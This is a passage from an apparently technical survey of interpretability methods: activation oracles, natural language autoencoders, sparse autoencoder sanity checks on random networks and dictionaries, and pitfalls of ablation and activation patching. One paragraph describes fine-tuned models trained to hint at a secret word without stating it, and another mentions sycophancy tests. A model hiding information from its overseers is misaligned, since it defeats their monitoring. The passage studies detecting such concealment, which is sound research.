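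In another experiment, they asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that another language model could solve from the preceding text, only about 5% remained. The oracle was better at detecting a weak "pirate" direction that they added to the activations. It did so at a strength where the generated text barely changed and a model reading that text detected nothing unusual.

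Some of the negative results may depend on the scoring. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that Qwen-based oracles often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. Confidence could likewise have differed in the 53 of 54 cases where the answers were identical. Bauer and colleagues also found that the oracle needed more than one activation to explain a change of reasoning. Its average grade rose from 1.26 out of 5 with the final token to 2.10 with the last 50 tokens, which was higher than the target model's grade when it answered the same question from the full text.

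Researchers can also keep the text constant and change the weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies existing verbalizers to fine-tuned copies of their target models. Other researchers had trained these copies to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers had not been trained on the copies, yet their descriptions stated the secret word at 14–27% of positions. When the text was the same, the verbalizers gave different answers for copies with different secrets. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the prompt would have given the same answer each time, so this is strong evidence that the descriptions can reflect the model's state.

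*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem in another way. It combines the activations of three words in an analogy and checks whether the verbalizer's description of the result contains the fourth. The combined vector does not come from any prompt, so there is no original text to recover. The verbalizer could still reach the answer by naming an input word and drifting to a related one, so the paper checks whether the answer depends on mentioning an input word and whether the third word's activation alone produces it. Both controls indicate that the answer comes from the combined vector.

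### Whether descriptions add to the transcript

For someone investigating a model's behaviour, the practical baseline is a capable reader with the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all their tests of what the descriptions recover. They use those tests to compare autoencoders with each other and cite other evidence that the descriptions matter. In one experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of a half-finished poem, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the reconstructed direction affects the output, but the edit might promote "mouse" even if the original description were wrong.

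Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with a transcript in *Would this change your answer?* They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested how edits to the prompt affected them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

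A separate language model then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour, using the transcript either alone or with access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model, and this held for predictors from three model families. The tools changed individual predictions, but the improvements and mistakes cancelled out. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link between the edited feature and the behaviour only 0.6% of the time. They usually mentioned both, so the predictor had to guess the cause from a correlation.

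This is a demanding test, and the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, was a much stronger reader than either target model. Bazzani and Mossing used a weaker reader, Qwen3-8B, to infer a blog author's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was from the descriptions.

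The information was therefore in the text, and Qwen's activations made some of it available even though Qwen could not report it when asked directly. Whether the descriptions add anything depends on who would otherwise read the text. The verbalizer is a copy of Qwen with extra training in describing what it receives, so that training may also account for some of the improvement. Testing a copy with similar training that read the text instead of the activations would show how much.

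## Sparse autoencoders tested on random networks and with random dictionaries

Unlike a probe, which is trained and checked against labels for a chosen property, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of directions from activations alone. Nobody knows which directions it should find in a language model, so researchers judge it by indirect scores. They often take high scores as support for two claims: that the network learned the features in the dictionary, and that the SAE found the features the network uses. Researchers have tested the first claim by randomising the network and the second by randomising the dictionary.

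### Training and scoring an autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strength of each latent, and a decoder, which adds up the latents' directions to reconstruct the activation:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

In the basic version, $f$ sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. Newer versions control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths at each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a latent becomes active.

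The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation.

Automated interpretability measures whether a short description can predict when a latent is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) asked a language model to describe each latent from examples, then to predict from the description alone how strongly the latent would activate on 540 tokens. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true strengths. Later methods ask the model only for yes-or-no judgements, which is much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source pipeline for this, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared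 with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Sparse probing tests whether single latents correspond to known concepts, such as the sentiment of a review. The researcher picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a probe on that latent alone.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes the right part of the output. In the RAVEL benchmark, the researcher replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged.

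### Autoencoders on random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with Gaussian random numbers in every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place
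- the model's own starting weights, which Pythia's developers had published
- a control that kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred

They trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens of web text, with 32 active latents and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the residual stream. They then sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the descriptions.

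They scored the descriptions mainly by "fuzzing", in which a scoring model receives a description and a set of passages with some tokens marked. In some passages the marked tokens activate the latent, and in others they do not. The model judges which passages are marked correctly. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

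The trained and random networks had similar scores at every model size, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues plot these aggregate results and also list scores for individual latents of Pythia-6.9B, two from every fourth layer. The table gives averages over those latents for four of the versions. Its last two columns show how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, where 0 means the latent responds to only one token.

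| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Token spread, layers 0–12 | Token spread, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Trained, noise as input | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each figure is an average over only eight latents, so small differences mean little. But in the later layers, the random networks' latents scored higher than the trained model's, so a researcher who used this score to choose between networks would pick the random ones.

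Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often far lower for the control. But the control is weak because it removes even the identity of the words. A random network that only preserves word identity will therefore resemble the trained model more than it resembles the control.

The pattern did not change with more training data or different dictionary sizes. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also trained very small autoencoders, with four active latents and a dictionary twice as wide as the residual stream. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their interpretability scores hardly changed.

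A wrong description can also score well. One latent in the fully random network has the description "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a fuzzing score of 0.946, but the five passages listed for it have nothing to do with gratitude. They contain words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir", which share the letters "cou".

Another common score cannot be used for this comparison. Cross-entropy recovery measures how well the network still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations. If $L$ is the normal loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ the loss with reconstructions and $L_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero, the score is

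$$1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

The ratio was 79% for the main autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied. A random network predicts text very badly with or without its activations, so $L_0 - L$ is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. On a trained network, a high ratio shows that the reconstructions preserve what the network needs for its predictions, but it measures the dictionary as a whole and doesn't show what any individual latent means.

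### The spread of a latent's activity over tokens

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' latents were simpler than the trained model's. To test this, they took the passages that activated a latent most and summed the latent's activation on each token. They then measured how widely the activation was spread across tokens with the entropy $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is token $v$'s share of the total.

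This measure did separate the networks. The spread increased with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random networks. A latent at layer 28 of a random network responded only to the ampersand and had a perfect fuzzing score. Another, at layer 24, responded only to "vegetables" and scored 0.96. A latent at layer 16 of the trained model responded to house numbers in European addresses. Its spread was 0.41 and its fuzzing score was 0.96, although its description mentioned only numbers used as identifiers in formal documents.

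Single-token latents are easy to describe, since the scoring model only has to check whether the marked word is the one in the description. They are also easy to learn, because the dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 latents and the vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens. Every token could have its own latent, with most of the dictionary left over.

In the early layers, the noise control had the highest spread of all because its latents responded to many unrelated tokens, so high spread alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Researchers therefore have to look at both spread and interpretability for each latent, since averaging the interpretability scores hides this difference.

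The first version of the paper argued that SAEs may provide limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The final version has a narrower title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and says that SAEs may capture more from trained networks than from random ones. The evidence supports this narrower claim. A high average score is not evidence that the network learned the features, but some individual latents depend on training.

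### Replies and earlier comparisons

Other researchers had replied similarly to the first version. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...*, commenters blamed the evaluation method and pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to interpret automatically. One said that an autoencoder trained on a random transformer would not find, for example, a latent that tracks position in the text. This is doubtful, because random transformers can carry position information too.

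The commenters also noted that the control was not new. Bricken and colleagues had shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing descriptions for them. In the trained model, they found latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and Arabic script, and base64 text. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens does. This result is compatible with that of Heap and colleagues, because Bricken and colleagues read the latents, whereas Heap and colleagues averaged automated scores over a hundred latents at a time.

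Board games allow a more objective comparison because the researcher knows what a good dictionary should contain. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and others trained autoencoders on transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello, then checked whether the latents corresponded to facts about the board, such as a knight on f3. Autoencoders trained on random-weight versions of the same transformers recovered much less of the board. The difference was clear for the same reason as in the Othello probe experiments.

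### Sparse structure preserved or created by random layers

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from a few latents only if the activations have some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues propose that a random network's activations could have this structure either because the text is already sparse and the random layers preserve that sparsity, or because the random layers create it.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary $D$, with strengths $z$ and some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

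$$W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The result has the same sparse strengths $z$ but a different dictionary, $WD$. Token embeddings are an extreme case, in which $z$ has only one nonzero entry that identifies the token.

To study nonlinear layers, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed the data through a two-layer MLP with random weights and trained autoencoders on the inputs and the outputs. They did the same with Gaussian noise of equal mean and variance. The autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the sparse inputs than to reconstruct the noise. For the MLP's outputs, this difference almost disappeared, and even the transformed noise could be reconstructed fairly easily with few active latents.

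This may be because the MLP's output, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, is already a sum of dictionary directions, the columns of $W_2$, weighted by the hidden units' activations. For random inputs, $\sigma$ sets about half of these activations to zero. Real word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

Heap and colleagues leave open which cause matters more in a random transformer. Either could be enough for good reconstruction. High interpretability scores also require a latent's activity to have a consistent relation to the text, because otherwise no description of it could succeed. Sparse structure that a random layer creates from noise has no such relation, so the high fuzzing scores must depend on each token having its own fixed embedding, whatever the random layers add.

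### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at random values while the encoder learns
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values
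- a frozen encoder, in which the projection that activates each latent stays random while the thresholds and the decoder learn

The experiment tests whether an autoencoder has to find the network's own features to score well. It doesn't test whether the network learned anything, because all of the autoencoders use activations from trained models.

The main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an average of 160 active per token. According to the paper, the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Their explained variance is 0.79, against 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoders.

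These figures take the best restricted version for each score. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK autoencoders, averaged over three seeds.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
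| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version comes close on every score. The soft-frozen decoder does well on causal editing but loses 13 points on probing with five latents, while the frozen decoder does well on probing but poorly on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues also helped the frozen decoder by drawing its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance was only 0.43.

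Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Because each condition had three seeds, the remaining comparisons are only weak evidence that the versions are equal.

The interpretability and sparse probing scores use only the strengths $z$, which come from the encoder. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can therefore do well on both even though its directions are random, because its encoder still learns from a trained network when each latent should be active. An autoencoder with a frozen encoder is the stricter control for these scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

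Even a random encoder can do fairly well on sparse probing, because the method selects the best of 73,728 latents, and almost any concept will correlate with some random projections of a trained network's activations. The frozen encoder's 0.64 is therefore a better baseline for this score than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

Causal editing has a similar problem with its baseline. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, the average of always failing to change the target attribute and always leaving the others alone. In Llama-3-8B, one restricted autoencoder had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet still scored 0.485 for causal editing. The fully trained autoencoder on the same layer scored 0.527. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The close agreement in these two cases shows mainly that none of the autoencoders could edit the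 model. Of the layers tested, editing worked well enough for a comparison only at layer 12 of Gemma, where the frozen decoder scored much closer to 0.5 than the fully trained autoencoder did.

### How much a cosine floor of 0.8 allows

The soft-frozen decoder provides most of the evidence for a match, and an obvious objection is that its directions are not very random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ has the form

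$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the latent can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to its starting value. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.021, so 0.6 is almost 29 standard deviations from zero.

Several latents together can match $u$ more closely than one can. If four equally active latents share the same $u$, their learned parts add up to a length of 2.4. Their random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they add up to only about 1.6. The sum has a cosine of 0.83 with $u$. The autoencoder has 160 active latents at each token, which is enough for many such combinations.

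Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any latent is less than $10^{-315}$. This shows that a single latent almost certainly cannot match an arbitrary feature exactly, but it does not rule out a partial match or a match by several latents. They also tried stricter floors, and the table also includes the fully frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which corresponds to a floor of 1.

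| Minimum cosine with the starting direction | Largest cosine with a new, perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

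Korznikov and colleagues report that probing and causal editing scores remain largely stable as the floor rises, and they take this as evidence that the scores do not depend on learned directions. The last row is evidence against this for causal editing. Between a floor of 0.95 and complete freezing, the causal editing score falls more than halfway to 0.5, and explained variance also falls sharply. Both evidently depend on a learned component, though a small one is enough. Single-latent probing hardly changes, so the objection does not explain that score's results. Korznikov and colleagues did not report interpretability scores for the stricter floors.

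The soft-frozen result still shows that an SAE can score well on causal editing when every one of its decoder directions is mostly random. A good score therefore does not justify the common practice of reading a single latent's decoder direction as the direction of a concept in the network.

### Recovering known features

Artificial data allow a direct test because the researcher knows the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, and generated samples that each had about 20 features active. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active latents. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

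When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only three. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other designs had found different dictionaries that reconstructed the samples reasonably well. Such reconstruction was therefore not enough to identify the correct dictionary, since many others could also achieve it.

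Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents in each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit does not match the data exactly, since the true number varies between samples by about 4.5 around its average of 20. BatchTopK, which allows for this variation, still failed.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

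The features in both versions occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the other designs. Explained variance ranked the designs in the same order as recovery did, so it can be useful for comparing designs at equal sparsity, even though a high value does not guarantee the right dictionary.

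TopK's advantage may not extend to language models. On Gemma's activations, the restricted versions of TopK were about as competitive with the fully trained version as the restricted versions of the other designs had been with theirs.

### Measures that could pass both tests

A better score should be high for an ordinary autoencoder on a trained network and low for both random networks and random dictionaries. Token spread combined with interpretability distinguishes trained networks from random ones, but it would probably also be high for random dictionaries, because the restricted autoencoders still take their input from a trained network. Korznikov and colleagues found latents in these autoencoders for expressions of future time and for words that describe kindness, each of which covers many different tokens.

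Agreement between training runs has the opposite weakness. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pairs the latents of two autoencoders by the cosine between their directions and measures how much their activity overlaps. It computes the latents' strengths with a sparse-coding algorithm instead of the learned encoder, which helps show whether a disagreement comes from the dictionary or the encoder. Two frozen decoders with different random directions could not agree on this measure. But two autoencoders trained on the same random network might agree well, since both could find the same single-token latents.

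Ordinary autoencoders can also learn different latents when trained with different seeds. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30% of latents matched across seeds for autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B.

A latent's effect on the network's output is the most promising basis for a score. Bricken and colleagues point out that an autoencoder never receives information about how later parts of the network use its latents. If a latent responds to base64 text and also makes base64 tokens more likely, its effect on the output is independent evidence about the network. They checked this by setting latents to zero and by holding them at high values while the model generated text. A random network would fail such a test, because its predictions have no sensible relation to the text. At layer 12 of Gemma, causal editing also distinguished the fully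 trained autoencoder from the frozen decoder, but not from the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new type of autoencoder, with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each score separately. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks. Neither group reports a score that passes both tests.

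## Interventions and the architectural effects that can mislead them

Probes, attention maps and most SAE scores describe a network's activations without testing what the network does with them. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. If the researcher changes nothing else, any change in the output must have come through that activation. A correlation between the activation and the output cannot show this, because the same text may cause both.

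Researchers also know a network's whole computation and can rerun it as often as they like with one value changed, which is rarely possible in other sciences. Interventions can still mislead, because the rest of the network reacts to the change and because the altered activation may be one the network never produces by itself.

### How the interventions work

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, records the score of the correct next token, and runs the model again with the component's output replaced. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the component's output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). The fall in the score measures how much the component mattered for that prompt.

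Activation patching uses a second prompt chosen to suit the research question. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves one component's activation from that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation inserted. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information that determines the answer.

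An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a proposed algorithm. The researcher claims that an activation holds one of the algorithm's variables, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. If the claim is right, copying the activation from a source prompt into a base prompt should change the network's answer just as copying the variable changes the algorithm's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

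The variable may occupy a single direction of the activation rather than all of it. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source prompts, patching along a unit vector $v$ gives

$$h' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by training it until the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts.

### Two pathways that can each do the job

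*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which ablating one component at a time is misleading. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. When the input is 1, setting either component to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still holds a 1. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output.

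Testing whether a circuit is sufficient also does not distinguish a functional explanation from an architectural correlation. The table compares the four possible circuits. For each one, every component outside the circuit is fixed at 0, so intervening on those components does not change the circuit's prediction.

| Circuit | Matches the network on ordinary inputs | Prediction when $X=0$ and $A$ is set to 1 | Prediction when $X=0$ and $B$ is set to 1 |
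|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | No | 0 | 0 |
| *The actual network* | – | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits reproduce the ordinary behaviour perfectly. The two smallest, $A$ alone and $B$ alone, are tied in size, and no rule that treats $A$ and $B$ alike can choose between them. Only the circuit with both components also predicts the result of setting one of them to 1. Setting $A$ to 1 is an interchange intervention because it gives $A$ the value it would have on the other input.

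The result here depends on the direction of the patch. Patching a 1 into $A$ on the input 0 changes the output, while patching a 0 into $A$ on the input 1 does not. If the output were 1 only when both copies were 1, the results would be reversed. Patching in both directions can therefore reveal redundancy that a single ablation misses. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which components duplicate each other, or on which inputs.

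### Self-repair after an ablation

Later components in a language model can change what they do after an ablation, whereas $B$ in the two-pathway network does the same thing whether or not $A$ is working. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The total effect is the change in the top token's score when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. The direct effect is only what the layer's own output adds to that score through the unembedding matrix.

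For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested. It should have done at least as much, since it may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

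Two simplified networks show how the MLP response differs from a backup. In both, an early layer writes $x$ into the stream. In the first, a later layer always subtracts what the early layer wrote. In the second, the later layer writes $x$ itself, but only if it is missing. Removing the early layer leaves the final output unchanged in both networks, but the early layer never made a net contribution in the first, while it normally supplies $x$ in the second. In the Chinchilla model, attention accounted for more of the response when earlier layers were ablated. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs that had stopped subtracting.

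McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general reason that models learn backups. Earlier researchers had suggested that it was.

### Repair by normalisation alone

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

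Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, which was odd because no attention or MLP in that model comes after them. The only thing left to respond is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the factor falls to some smaller $S'$ and everything that remains gets amplified. The score changes by

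$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect.

A small change in length is enough to create the appearance of repair. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the head's contribution appears to have been repaired, although no component behaves differently.

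The size of the effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the normalisation factor fell on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation removes a vector without replacing it, which usually shortens the stream. Resample ablation inserts another vector of similar length, so the stream shrinks mainly when the original output pointed in the stream's direction. In some cases zero ablation raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping.

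Averaged over many layers, normalisation compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also describe this figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If total repair were 60% of the direct effect, normalisation would account for half of the repair. They treat the number as a rough indication, and their method may inflate it because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. With this cap, equal numbers of −30% and +30% values would average 15% instead of zero.

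A comparison with a random-weight network would probably not reveal this effect, even though the architecture produces it. The first term in the formula multiplies the correct token's score, which is close to zero in an untrained network. A better control is to hold the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation. Any repair that remains must come from the later attention heads and MLPs.

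In the last MLP of several models, a few neurons accounted for large parts of the self-repair, often because they stopped lowering the correct token's score. Which neurons contributed most varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

GPT-2 Small also shows evidence of real backup. When researchers ablate the heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence, other heads in later layers take over. Rushing and Nanda gave these later heads the residual stream that the earlier ones normally read, and the later heads began copying names without any ablation. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal that a name is needed, which the earlier heads usually remove by copying the name. Induction heads, by contrast, do not seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

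Self-repair makes a small ablation effect weak evidence that a component is unimportant. A large effect is more reliable evidence that a component is important. Because importance varies greatly between components, an ablation that underestimates all of them will still identify most of the important ones. A circuit search is more likely to misclassify the borderline components.

### Switching on a dormant pathway

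Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, while patching along a learned direction can make one look more important than it is. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. An input $x$ gives the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second has a strong connection but is always zero, so only the third passes the signal on.

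Now patch from an input $x'$ into $x$ along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third unit entirely. The patched activation is

$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right),$$

and the output is $2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$. The patch works perfectly. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and because $v$ ties the two units together, the patch writes that difference into the second unit, which normally never changes.

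The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small it has 3,072 units, which an output matrix maps to 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that the name-copying heads in later layers read it, but had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

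DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that seemed to hold the position. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names each patch closed, and how often the model's prediction switched to the wrong name.

| Patch in layer 8 | Gap closed | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
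| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly favoured the correct name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

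The MLP result does not depend on anything the MLP has learned. When Makelov and colleagues replaced its weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random MLP's hidden units also vary with the position of the names, and its output matrix also maps most dimensions of the hidden activation space to zero. Makelov and colleagues expect such a direction in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

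The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that switched a recalled fact, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that a popular fact-editing method, which makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix, is nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction. This would explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

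### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the researchers behind DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They objected that good explanations also fail the test. They applied it to the third hidden unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction lies among the directions that don't affect the output. After they removed this part, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change.

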